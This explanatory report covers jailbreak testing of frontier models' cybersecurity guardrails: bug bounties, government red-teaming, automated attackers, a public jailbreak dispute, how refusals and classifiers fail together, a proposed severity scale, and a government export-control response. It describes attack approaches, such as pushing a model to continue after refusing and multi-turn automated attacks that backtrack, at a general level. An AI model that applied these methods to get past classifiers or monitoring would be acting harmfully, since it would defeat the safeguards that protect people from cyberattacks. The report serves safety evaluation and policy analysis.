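A company's claim that nobody has found a universal jailbreak means little unless readers know how much effort went into looking for one. Anthropic defined its goal for Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers in terms of time, expecting that even leading experts would need several days of non-stop attacks to break them. It planned to update the classifiers quickly if a universal jailbreak became public.

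A simple calculation shows how much an unsuccessful search can prove. Suppose testers discover universal jailbreaks at random, at an average rate of one every 333 hours. The chance that they find none in 1,000 hours is

e^(−1000/333) ≈ 5%

So 1,000 hours without a discovery is good evidence against a rate higher than one every 333 hours, but it can't rule out a lower rate. Ten people working full time would put in 333 hours in about a week.

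The calculation also wrongly treats all hours as equal. A thousand people who try for an hour each will probably repeat many of the same failures, while a skilled team can build on what it learns. Anthropic saw this with its text cascade, which held out against paid testers until outside experts with automated tools found universal jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reported that the cascade's successor had "no universal jailbreak yet discovered", based on about 1,700 hours of testing.

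### What testers found on Fable 5

A bug bounty pays outsiders for the weaknesses they find in a system. It is a good way to try many different ideas, and it measures what people can do for the money on offer under the competition's rules. It is weaker evidence of what attackers could do if they had better tools, more time or a reason to keep their discoveries secret. Government red-teaming measures what a small group of specialists can achieve, often with methods they developed on other companies' models. But the group's people and ideas are limited, and it may get access only shortly before release.

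Anthropic based most of its guardrail testing for Fable 5 on realistic attack tasks, such as exploiting software flaws, writing ransomware and taking over a target system. It chose tasks that Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 could usually complete, so if testers couldn't get Fable 5 to do them, the reason was probably the guardrails rather than a lack of ability.

The bounty had a public and a private part. By 5 June 2026, the public part had received about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic estimates took around 1,000 hours. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, and only two attacks succeeded, both on simpler tasks with legitimate uses. The public testers attacked Claude Opus 4.8, although people often describe this as a test of Fable 5. The guardrails were very similar to Fable 5's, with the same classifier and only a different activation probe.

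The private part did test Fable 5 itself, and none of its 2,000 submissions succeeded. This adds little evidence, however, because at the public part's rate of two successes per 100,000 attempts, 2,000 submissions would produce 0.04 successes on average.

The rules also made the bounty harder than a real attack. Participants couldn't connect their own software to the model through the API, which ruled out highly automated attacks, and they couldn't go back to an earlier point in the conversation after a block. Anthropic partly made up for this with an automated attacker built on a version of Opus 4.7 without refusal training. It could exchange up to 400 messages with the target and go back whenever a guardrail stopped it. The attacker got Opus 4.7 to complete 73% of a set of short tasks, Opus 4.8 to complete 57%, and Fable 5 to complete only 5%.

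SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* quotes Anthropic as saying that some of those tasks could be as simple as encrypting files on a remote server, and that the company had seen no successful jailbreak of its production system on more complex, realistic tasks. The remaining 5% is therefore probably less worrying than it sounds, though a better attacker than Opus 4.7 might have done more with the same 400 messages.

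UK AISI's testers made faster progress, and within a few hours they had a jailbreak that got Fable 5 to answer single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it to take several steps of an attack as an agent, but they couldn't reliably get it to complete a long task. They were still improving the method when Anthropic released the model.

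| Tester | Effort | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Public bounty | About 100,000 attempts, around 1,000 hours | Two narrow jailbreaks |
| Private bounty | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreaks |
| UK AISI | A few hours, then about two days | Answers to single questions, then some steps of longer attacks |
| Trajectory Labs | Five days adapting an earlier attack, and about five seeking a universal jailbreak | An exploit for one Firefox flaw and some simpler tasks |
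| 10a Labs | About 20 hours | No success in creating ransomware |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Up to 400 messages per task | 5% of short tasks completed |

Most of the work by the private testing companies Trajectory Labs and 10a Labs used Opus 4.8 with similar guardrails, as did the public bounty. Another partner, that Anthropic doesn't name, tried 30 public jailbreaks on the final version of Fable 5 and got no help with single harmful questions. UK AISI had got such help within hours with an attack it developed itself. A test with well-known jailbreaks mainly shows whether the company has updated its guardrails to block them.

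Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says that the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total testing the guardrails without finding a universal jailbreak. It doesn't break the total down by tester, so most of those hours could have come from experts or from less skilled testers. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models, later examined the guardrails too. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that the guardrails were "extraordinarily strong", but Anthropic's account doesn't give the hours they spent or the tasks they tried.

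### The public claim after launch

Soon after Fable 5's release, a well-known jailbreaker who uses the name Pliny the Liberator claimed to have jailbroken it. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that Pliny posted screenshots of answers about cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation, along with what appeared to be the model's internal instructions.

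Anthropic replied that this was not a jailbreak of its safety systems. It said that Pliny had persuaded the model to continue after it had declined, which is possible with nearly all language models, but had not got past the separate classifiers that guard against the worst dangers. It added that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5 and that the others contained only general, public information. Anthropic also reviewed recent use of the model and found no sign that anyone had bypassed the classifiers to get truly dangerous help.

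The two sides partly meant different things by "jailbreak". Getting a model to answer after it has refused defeats one guardrail, so it is reasonable to call that a jailbreak, but Anthropic could also reasonably say that it didn't matter much. Only Anthropic could check the logs. An outsider with a few screenshots couldn't tell whether Fable 5 or its fallback model had written an answer, or whether the classifiers had let through something more serious elsewhere.

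Anthropic soon responded to the Amazon researchers' finding by training a new classifier that blocks their technique in over 99% of cases. That figure applies only to this technique, and people might still get the same help with a different one.

### OpenAI's tests of Astra

OpenAI tests separately how well the model and the complete system resist jailbreaks. To test the model, it switches off the surrounding classifiers and uses fixed sets of jailbreak prompts. The figures below are the shares of these prompts that each model refused.

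| Type of request | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 5.8% | 97.3% |
| Biology, severe | 10.3% | 98.2% |
| Violence, moderate | 21.6% | 94.7% |
| Violence, severe | 48.3% | 98.3% |
| Cybersecurity | 59.0% | 91.5% |

OpenAI gives a 95% confidence interval of 88.4% to 94.4% for Astra's cybersecurity result and 53.9% to 64.1% for Sol's, so chance doesn't explain the difference. The choice of prompts favours Astra and might explain some of it. Suppose two models each fail on 10% of all jailbreaks, independently of each other. If a tester keeps only the jailbreaks that defeat the first model, that model will score 0% and the second 90%. The same effect makes Sol look far worse on these prompts than it would on a fresh set or in ordinary use.

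Astra's 91.5% refusal rate is more informative than the size of the improvement. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, two cheaper models that OpenAI released later in September, refused 79.8% and 87.5% of the same cybersecurity prompts. Some of Luna's resistance may come from refusing too much in general.

A fixed set of prompts also can't show what happens when an attacker learns from each refusal. OpenAI therefore runs a second test in which an automated attacker holds a conversation and changes its approach. The model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of *n* attempts. If it resists each attempt with probability *q*, and the attempts are independent, it resists them all with probability

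qⁿ

A model that resists 99% of single attempts would withstand 10 attempts about 90% of the time, 100 about 37%, and 500 less than 1%. Astra did better than earlier models on this test, and the attackers were unlike those used in its training.

OpenAI then attacked Astra with all its guardrails switched on. Jailbreaks reported for earlier models no longer produced working exploits on ExploitBench, a set of tasks based on real flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. But OpenAI's automated searches found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits, and OpenAI added protections against them.

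One part of this search used about 200,000 hours of processor time (nearly 23 years on a single processor) to run Astra, not counting the time used to run the models attacking it. The attackers could read Astra's private reasoning and OpenAI's internal policies, which outsiders can't, so they should have found weaknesses with less effort than a real attacker would need.

Four private companies also attacked Astra, with extra information about which guardrail had blocked each attempt. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. A jailbreak has to unlock help that the policy forbids, and OpenAI then measures how much of its hacking ability the model keeps. This second check is sensible because an attacker gains little from a jailbreak that makes the model incompetent. But OpenAI doesn't report how many hours the companies spent, so their result is hard to compare with Anthropic's.

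### How the effort needed has changed

UK AISI's tests of models from several companies give the best public picture of the trend. UKTN's *AI safeguards improving but still vulnerable, report finds* (2025) says that the time UK AISI's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose roughly 40-fold, from minutes to several hours. Davies reports a similar increase for some models, from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. UK AISI still found a way past the guardrails of every system it tested.

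The protection was also uneven. It took about 5 hours to get help with biological misuse, but only 10 minutes to get other harmful content. Companies had evidently focused on the dangers that worried them most. Open-weight models were about 15 times easier to jailbreak than closed ones.

More capable models were not reliably safer. Davies compared models' scores on general ability tests with their resistance to jailbreaks and found an R² of 0.097, so ability accounted for less than 10% of the variation in resistance. Resistance improved mainly through deliberate engineering, so a company that neglects this work can't expect its next generation of models to be safer by default.

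Progress since then is harder to measure. In April 2026, according to CNAS, UK AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours, about as long as the better models had lasted in 2025. UK AISI got Fable 5 to answer single questions within a few hours, but after two more days it still couldn't get the model to complete long tasks reliably. It warned against comparing that time with its other results, because the testing period was short and it had to adapt its methods to long tasks.

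UK AISI announced in February 2026 that automated methods had also defeated the strongest deployed classifiers. Companies have responded by automating more of their own attacks. Anthropic used internal automated attackers to generate new training examples for Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers, giving more weight to long tasks. It also doubled the number of staff working on the problem in the month before launch. OpenAI used automated attacks to find universal jailbreaks and improved GPT-5.6's protection against them, then did the same for Astra.

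There is some evidence that this helped. Trajectory Labs spent about five days trying UK AISI's automated method against guardrails like Fable 5's. It got some answers to single questions and made limited progress on longer tasks, but found no universal jailbreak.

### When the same request fools two guardrails

Defence in depth works best when the guardrails miss different requests. Suppose that out of 10,000 dangerous requests, a model would answer 1,000 (10%) and a classifier would miss 200 (2%). The table shows how many could get past both.

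| How the errors are related | Requests that get past both | Share of all dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20 | 0.2% |
| Half of the classifier's misses also fool the model | 100 | 1% |
| All of the classifier's misses also fool the model | 200 | 2% |

In general,

P(both miss) = P(model misses) × P(classifier misses, given that the model has missed)

If the errors are independent, this is 0.10 × 0.02 = 0.002. If every request that gets past the classifier also gets past the model, the second factor rises to 0.20 and the result is 0.02. The classifier alone would also miss 2%, so the model's refusals add no protection.

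Classifiers can block dangerous requests when a model fails to refuse them. If Anthropic's account is right, the attack Pliny claimed targeted the model's refusals but left the classifiers intact. With the early version of GPT-6.2 Astra, the classifiers still blocked requests that the model had stopped refusing. Both safeguards can fail when a request is disguised so well that the model and the classifier treat it as harmless work.

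These percentages also apply to a fixed collection of requests, but an attacker doesn't choose requests at random. Even a 0.2% failure rate is no protection against an attacker who can find a request that gets past both guardrails and keep using it. Independent guardrails make such a request take longer to find, which gives the company more chances to notice the attempts.

Anthropic aimed to make any jailbreak of Fable 5 either narrow or very hard to find, and relied on monitoring to detect and stop the ones that worked.

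### What later review adds

Reviewing an account's conversations afterwards can't take back an answer, so it is most useful when an attacker needs many of them.

Suppose later review has a 10% chance of detecting each successful jailbreak. Someone who needs only one answer escapes detection 90% of the time. Someone who needs 20 answers escapes only if the review misses all of them:

0.9²⁰ ≈ 12%

The real chance would be higher if the disguise that got past the classifier also got past the review. Failed attempts also leave evidence. Participants in the public bounty made about 50,000 attempts for each success. Many people shared that work, but a single account with even a few hundred blocked hacking requests would be easy to spot.

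OpenAI makes a similar assumption in its planning for Astra. In biology, it worries less about one dangerous answer getting through, because it expects an attacker to need repeated, tailored help with laboratory problems. In cybersecurity, it looks at whole operations, because a user can combine individually allowed steps across several conversations and even accounts.

Anthropic can do this kind of review on Fable 5 because it stores conversations for 30 days. If it learns of a new jailbreak, it can search the stored conversations for other people who used it, find out what they obtained, and train the classifiers on real examples. Anthropic says this policy carries "real costs for us with customers".

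The thirty-day window also limits review, because someone who spreads an attack over several months may leave too little evidence in any one period. A banned user can try again under another name. Review is better at shortening long misuse campaigns than at preventing quick ones, since a hacking attack may be over in a few hours, before anyone has read the logs.

Outside researchers can help by reporting the bypasses they find. UK AISI's *From bugs to bypasses*, written with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explores how the practice of reporting software flaws could work for AI guardrails. Anthropic opened a programme for jailbreak reports on HackerOne, a platform that many companies use for security reports, and started setting up a team to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock. OpenAI also has a 24-hour response programme. Both companies need a way to decide which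 reports are urgent.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Software companies share a system for rating flaws, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, but the AI industry had no equivalent for jailbreaks. After the dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. In July 2026, Anthropic published an early version, Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), which scores jailbreaks on four axes.

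| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Other tools can already do the same | Produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | How many targets or kinds of attack it works on | Works on a single flaw | Works on many different tasks |
| Ease of weaponisation | How little effort it takes to turn the technique into an attack | Needs skilled prompting and many retries | Works within one or two tries |
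| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Takes months of specialist work, or a trusted finder keeps it secret | Already public |

Capability gain concerns expertise in hacking, while ease of weaponisation concerns skill at using AI models. A technique could be very hard to use and still give an experienced hacker new capabilities. Capability gain also depends on the quality of the output. If a jailbroken model produces 50 supposed flaws and only two are real, an attacker needs expertise to find those two, so the gain is lower.

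The sum of the four scores determines the level: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. If each level were three times as serious, for example, a CJS-4 jailbreak would be 27 times as serious as a CJS-1.

Adding the scores makes sense when one more point on an axis means several times more danger, because adding points then has the same effect as multiplying the dangers. The exception is a jailbreak that gives an attacker nothing new, which isn't dangerous however broad or well publicized it is. Anthropic therefore rates any jailbreak that scores zero for capability gain as CJS-0, whatever its other scores.

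Reviewers may raise the calculated level but can't lower it. They might raise it if the model has revealed a critical, previously unknown flaw in widely used software, even through a narrow or unreliable technique. They might also raise it if the weakness will take a long time to repair or becomes much worse when combined with another jailbreak.

Anthropic's Log4Shell example shows how the score depends on the date. A jailbreak that got a model to find this flaw in December 2021, before any other tool could, would have been rated serious. The same jailbreak today would score zero for capability gain and would therefore be rated CJS-0.

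A rating can therefore become too high when other tools catch up, or too low if someone publishes a previously secret technique. A company would have to repeat the assessment from time to time and include the date whenever it quotes a score.

### Who should do the scoring

A developer may use the scale to judge its own failures, and it has a reason to prefer a low score because a high one could lead to bad publicity or government action. The floor rule gives only limited protection against this bias. It stops reviewers from lowering the level after the calculation, but the developer can still influence the result by choosing the four scores.

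Capability gain leaves the most room for judgement, and it matters most because a score of zero overrides everything else. Justifying a zero requires showing that existing tools can do the same thing. The answer can depend on which tools count, how skilled the user is and how many attempts they get. If a developer tests eight rival models and publishes the results, outsiders can check them, but the developer still chooses the tests.

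A jailbreak scores zero on the discoverability axis if a trusted finder keeps it confidential, which rewards responsible reporting. But someone else could still find the same technique, and the developer can't know whether that has already happened.

Four days before Anthropic announced its plans, CNAS proposed that CAISI and the National Security Agency receive reports of jailbreaks, reproduce them, test them on other companies' models and judge how serious they are. The proposal rates seriousness on four axes: universality, depth, unlocks (how dangerous the released help is) and diffusion (how many people can obtain or reproduce the technique). Three of these closely resemble breadth, capability gain and discoverability in Anthropic's scale.

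The main difference is depth, meaning whether a jailbreak works on one question or throughout a long task. CJS has no separate axis for depth, although it could affect several CJS scores. UK AISI's results on Fable 5 suggest that CJS should have one, because AISI's testers needed hours to get single answers but had not reliably achieved complete attacks after days.

CNAS also wants the response to a jailbreak to match its severity, from fixing a single weakness to limiting access to verified users or withdrawing the model. In its June outline, Anthropic commits to immediately start deploying preliminary protections against the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using to cause devastating damage to power grids or banks.

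Government scoring would reduce the conflict of interest, but officials depend on the developer for logs and technical help, and a government may have political reasons to exaggerate or play down a danger. An independent body could collect the developer's evidence and proposed scores, then repeat the most important tests itself. That would be slower than letting the company decide, so urgent repairs would have to start before the final rating.

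Anthropic invited criticism of the July draft and expected to revise it. In September, OpenAI said it was working with industry partners on a common jailbreak rating system, but didn't say whether the system would build on CJS. For Astra, OpenAI used its own criteria, based on how much forbidden help a jailbreak unlocks and how much of the model's ability remains. Anthropic might still give a score above zero to a jailbreak that OpenAI's testers would dismiss because it weakens the model too much, if the weakened model could do something that other tools can't.

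## How governments used guardrails in release decisions

When Amazon's researchers got past one of Fable 5's guardrails in June 2026, the industry had no agreed scale for rating jailbreaks, so the US government had to judge this jailbreak without one. It did have people who could test guardrails, since CAISI and UK AISI had each spent about two years examining advanced AI models, often before release.

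### What government testers do

Government testers try to find out how much an unreleased model could help an attacker without guardrails, and how much work it takes to get that help with the guardrails on. The first result determines how much the second matters. A jailbreak that gets a model to attempt an exploit poses little risk if the model can't write one that works.

The testers tell the developer what flaws they find, and the developer fixes them. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes universal jailbreaks that the two bodies tailored to Anthropic's defences. Anthropic used these jailbreaks to improve its filters. The two bodies also built an automated system that turned a weaker jailbreak into a universal one.

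This testing has no pass mark. Every system UK AISI had tested by the end of 2025 could be jailbroken, so all of them would have failed a test that allowed no jailbreaks. Neither UK AISI nor CAISI can forbid a release. UK AISI is a research organisation, not a regulator, and CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Commerce Department agency that develops technical standards.

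Both governments tested Fable 5's guardrails in the weeks before its launch. Anthropic's system card disclosed UK AISI's partial success against them, so the public could learn on launch day that the guardrails were strong but not perfect.

### The executive order of 2 June

A week before that launch, President Trump signed an order on advanced AI and cybersecurity, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Much of it concerns cyber defence. It gave agencies 30 days to start strengthening government computer systems and to help organisations such as rural hospitals and community banks get better security tools. The Treasury also had 30 days to form a clearinghouse where the AI industry and operators of critical infrastructure could coordinate how they find software flaws and distribute fixes.

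The part about releases gave agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to set up two things. One was a classified set of tests for hacking ability, with a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and the protection of sensitive government networks, decides which models qualify. The other was a voluntary framework under which a developer can:

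- ask the government whether a model in development is likely to be covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners;
- work with the government to choose those partners.

The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners. A developer that follows the whole sequence therefore shows the model to the government first, then to selected defenders, and later to the public. This gives defenders time to find and repair flaws before attackers can use the same model.

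The order defines covered models by what they can do and never mentions guardrails. It also states that nothing in the release section authorises a mandatory licence or any other compulsory approval for new models.

### Three days of public access

Anthropic released Fable 5 and the less guarded Mythos 5 on 9 June, almost eight weeks before the deadline for the new tests and framework. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to Anthropic said that the company had told the government several times about the planned release and that the government hadn't objected.

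On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon called administration officials about its researchers' report. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and one of the cloud companies that sell its models. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

Officials spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. The Anthropic source told Axios that the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take down both versions because of a "national security threat", with no further details. The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

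The order was a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, described in a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic needed a licence from the Commerce Department before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, and faced criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed. The restriction covered foreigners living in the United States, including some of Anthropic's own employees, because export law treats the transfer of controlled technology to a foreign national as a "deemed export", even if the technology never leaves the country.

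Anthropic had no reliable way to immediately check users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. The NSA, which was using Mythos, was among the organisations affected, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026).

### Export controls as a response to a jailbreak

Lutnick wrote in the letter that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models, according to Reuters, which saw a copy (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, Dawn, 2026). But Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the concern.

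A jailbreak can be relevant to export control because only guardrails separate Fable 5 from the underlying model's abilities. If a foreign intelligence service could reliably remove them, access to Fable 5 would give it something close to Mythos 5.

A ban based on nationality is an odd remedy for a faulty guardrail. An American criminal could have used the same bypass, while a hospital in an allied country would have lost access. Anthropic was already blocking users in adversary countries, according to Axios. The order also covered Mythos 5, whose users were already allowed to do much of the work that Fable 5's guardrails block. This suggests that the jailbreak prompted the order, but that officials were worried about the spread of the model's abilities in general.

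Lutnick relied on a 2018 law that lets the Commerce Department control emerging technologies essential to national security. An expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. Other specialists doubted that it applied, because customers use an AI model remotely on the developer's computers, and export rules don't generally control remote access. On 18 June, in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), members of Congress called the action a significant new application of export control powers.

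### The dispute over Amazon's report

Everyone agreed that Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one of them, but they disagreed about how much this mattered.

The public evidence doesn't support the strongest version of the government's case. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the full hacking abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. If so, the guardrails had failed at their main purpose. But in Anthropic's tests, much weaker models did the same work, and nobody has published an example of the workaround getting Fable 5 to do something that only a Mythos-class model could do.

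Officials also complained about Anthropic's attitude. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the shutdown would never have happened if Anthropic had "moved to fix or pause access" instead of dismissing the finding as isolated. A senior official told Fox Business that the exchange had damaged trust. Sources close to Anthropic replied that the first call contained no details, that the company had never refused to fix anything, and that its executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes.

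These complaints are about how a company responds to a jailbreak. A company with excellent guardrails can still respond too slowly when someone gets past them. But Anthropic could hardly have fixed a fault within 90 minutes if nobody had told it what the fault was. The two sides' accounts of what officials disclosed on Friday contradict each other, and neither side has published a record of the calls.

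The government had reportedly told Anthropic that Fable 5 would be the first test case for the new executive order. That may explain why officials felt the company had failed to meet expectations, although the order's tests and framework didn't exist yet. Relations were already poor because Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

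In its statement that Friday, Anthropic disagreed that a narrow jailbreak justified recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It argued that applying the same standard across the industry would stop nearly all new releases. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a process set out in law that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

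Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read the report after Anthropic shared it with her and agreed that the response was out of proportion. She called the method "Defense Oriented Prompting", meaning that the researchers had asked for things defenders need (Ma, 2026, *‘It’s not a jailbreak’*). She told Axios that every AI model should be able to help defenders in this way.

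This objection is consistent with the report's contents, but it doesn't fully settle whether there was a jailbreak, because the researchers did get help that Anthropic meant to withhold as a safety margin. The stronger objection is that this help wasn't dangerous.

Two days after the shutdown, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. Many of them use such models in their work, so they stood to lose from the ban, but they were also well placed to judge how useful the reported help would be to an attacker.

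### Whether officials could demand guardrails that nobody can bypass

Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on 15 June, and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross also attended. According to a Reuters report in Dawn, the government wanted assurances that the models could not be used to harm the United States.

No developer can honestly give that assurance if it means that nobody will ever get past the guardrails. As CNAS explains in its analysis of the episode, a model or classifier learns the boundary between allowed and forbidden requests from a limited set of examples, so the boundary it learns is always approximate. Better examples bring it closer to the intended line, but some requests will still fall on the wrong side.

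Officials could ask for a more modest standard, such as guardrails that take experts many days to defeat, or a promise to repair serious failures within hours. A company can test how long its guardrails hold up and prepare to make repairs quickly. The government published no such standard during the negotiations, so outsiders couldn't tell how close Anthropic was to meeting its demands.

### The less guarded model returned first

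On 26 June, Lutnick allowed about 100 organisations to use Mythos 5 again. His letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), said that Anthropic's work with the government had "yielded significant progress". The department had assessed "diversion risks", the chance that a controlled technology reaches people who shouldn't have it, and Lutnick had concluded that appropriate safeguards were in place.

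| From | Fable 5 (strong guardrails) | Mythos 5 (fewer guardrails) |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Public | Selected defenders |
| 12 June | Nobody | Nobody |
| 26 June | Nobody | About 100 approved organisations |
| 1 July | Public | Approved US organisations, with wider access under discussion |

Mythos 5, the version with fewer guardrails, came back first because the government knew who would be using it. The letter listed the approved organisations in an annex and also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Lutnick could change the list at any time. Controlling who had access to Mythos 5 provided most of the protection that guardrails provide for a public model, much as it does in the companies' trusted access programmes. Fable 5 was meant for anyone who signed up, so the government had to rely on its guardrails.

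Fortune (2026) reported that the letter did not make clear what Anthropic had needed to do to satisfy officials about jailbreaks.

### What changed before Fable 5 came back

Four days later, the Commerce Department withdrew the controls on both models. Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 on 1 July.

The visible technical change was the new classifier, which Anthropic says blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* gives a figure of 99.9%, which isn't in Anthropic's announcement. In the remaining cases, Anthropic says, the model may provide some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker.

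The government's intervention was meant to block a technique that Anthropic considered harmless. Because the classifier also produced more false positives, the intervention made Fable 5 less useful for some ordinary programming, at least for a while.

Anthropic also made four commitments to the US government:

1. **Early access.** For models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, government testers will get the guardrails as well as the model before a broad release, with Anthropic staff to help them.
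2. **Fast reporting.** Anthropic will investigate significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse quickly, notify the government, and share the new guardrails so that officials can test them.
3. **Joint research.** Anthropic will create teams to work on shared government priorities and provide a significant amount of computing power for government testing.
4. **A common standard.** Anthropic will work with the government and other companies on a voluntary standard for security and testing.

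The first commitment fills a gap in the executive order, which gives the government access to a model but doesn't mention its guardrails. The second most directly addresses what went wrong in June, when officials heard about a jailbreak from one of the developer's investors in a late-night call. Next time there is a serious jailbreak, the developer should tell officials itself and provide technical evidence.

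Lutnick's letter of 30 June described the agreement in similar terms. Baran (2026), in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, reports that, according to the letter, the department based its decision to lift the controls on Anthropic's promises to detect and report security risks, work with the government on releasing current and future models, and disclose malicious use of Fable or Mythos. The department kept the right to restore the controls if Anthropic broke these promises or circumstances changed.

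Anthropic and Lutnick stressed different reasons for the reversal. Anthropic's announcement emphasized the new classifier and CAISI's high opinion of both the old and new guardrails. The published passages of Lutnick's letters mentioned diversion risks and cooperation, but not the classifier or CAISI's results. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* noted that it wasn't immediately clear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials.

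If Anthropic has described CAISI's view correctly, the government already considered the original guardrails very strong, and the new classifier improved them only narrowly. The promises about future conduct may then have mattered at least as much as the new classifier. CAISI's own account would help settle this, since Anthropic had an interest in quoting the most favourable part of CAISI's opinion.

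### How the Commerce Department defended the decision

In July, Jeffrey Kessler, head of the department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, answered a House committee's questions about the episode. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said of the June order, according to S&P Global (2026). He said it was based on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When members asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said CAISI was responsible for that work.

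The government had less than a day for such an evaluation, between Amazon's call on Thursday evening and the order on Friday. CAISI might have relied on its earlier tests of the model, but those had not led the government to object to the launch. Kessler did not say what CAISI concluded that day, which makes his answer harder to assess.

He also confirmed that the State, Defense and Energy departments hadn't formally reviewed the order, as they would an export licence application. The law allows the department to skip this review when it notifies a single company by private letter that an export needs a licence. Skipping it lets the department act faster, which would be valuable if someone discovered a truly dangerous jailbreak, but it also means that fewer people check the evidence before a product is withdrawn.

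Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the government was making major policy through private letters instead of rules that apply equally to everyone. Christopher Padilla, who oversaw export controls under George W. Bush, wrote on LinkedIn that the affair showed "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking", CyberScoop reported. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned in June that AI companies might respond by keeping more models private or by telling the government less about possible weaknesses.

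Kessler didn't think more regulation necessarily meant more security. When asked how the government could get the next company to come forward voluntarily, he said companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they didn't follow the executive order. The order doesn't authorise compulsory approval, so the pressure on companies comes from a separate law and from the example of Fable 5.

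### GPT-5.6 and the meaning of voluntary

OpenAI was the first company to release a comparable model under these conditions. In late June, two White House offices asked it to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. A source said officials acted because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" abilities and they wanted to be sure its guardrails were adequate.

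OpenAI agreed, but said it didn't want this to become the normal way of releasing models. CAISI ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. The public launch followed on 9 July, about two weeks after the request.

The source described this to Axios as a green light from the government. A White House official objected that "No such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). But a week earlier, Lutnick had announced that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5.

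Both statements can be technically correct. Anthropic needed official approval because it was under an export order, and OpenAI wasn't. In practice the difference is small, because a company that has just watched a competitor lose its best product for 18 days is unlikely to refuse a request from the same government. One person told Axios in June that the result was a "de-facto licensing regime".

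The GPT-5.6 case also shows that officials were considering more than guardrails. An administration official had said in June that any model at or above the level of Mythos would have to go through the government, so that national security agencies could harden their own defences. Even perfect guardrails wouldn't remove that reason for a delay, since another developer might soon release a similar model without guardrails.

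### The release of GPT-6 Astra

Astra was a more dangerous model for the government to consider. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking, and that it would work with government agencies to test the model's capabilities. OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September and released the model two days later.

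The flaws in Amazon's report were trivial compared with those Astra had found in a widely used browser. OpenAI's experts had told Astra to attack the browser without giving it any ideas of their own. After 29 hours, it had found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a working attack. That version of the browser lacked some of the usual protections, so the experts asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours.

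The case for a public release therefore depended on keeping such abilities from ordinary users. OpenAI tested how often Astra completed sensitive security tasks with ordinary access and with Daybreak Blue, a less restrictive setting for verified defenders.

| Task | Ordinary access | Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code that demonstrates an exploit | 2.4% | 92.0% |
| Simulating an attack to test defences | 7.4% | 76.9% |

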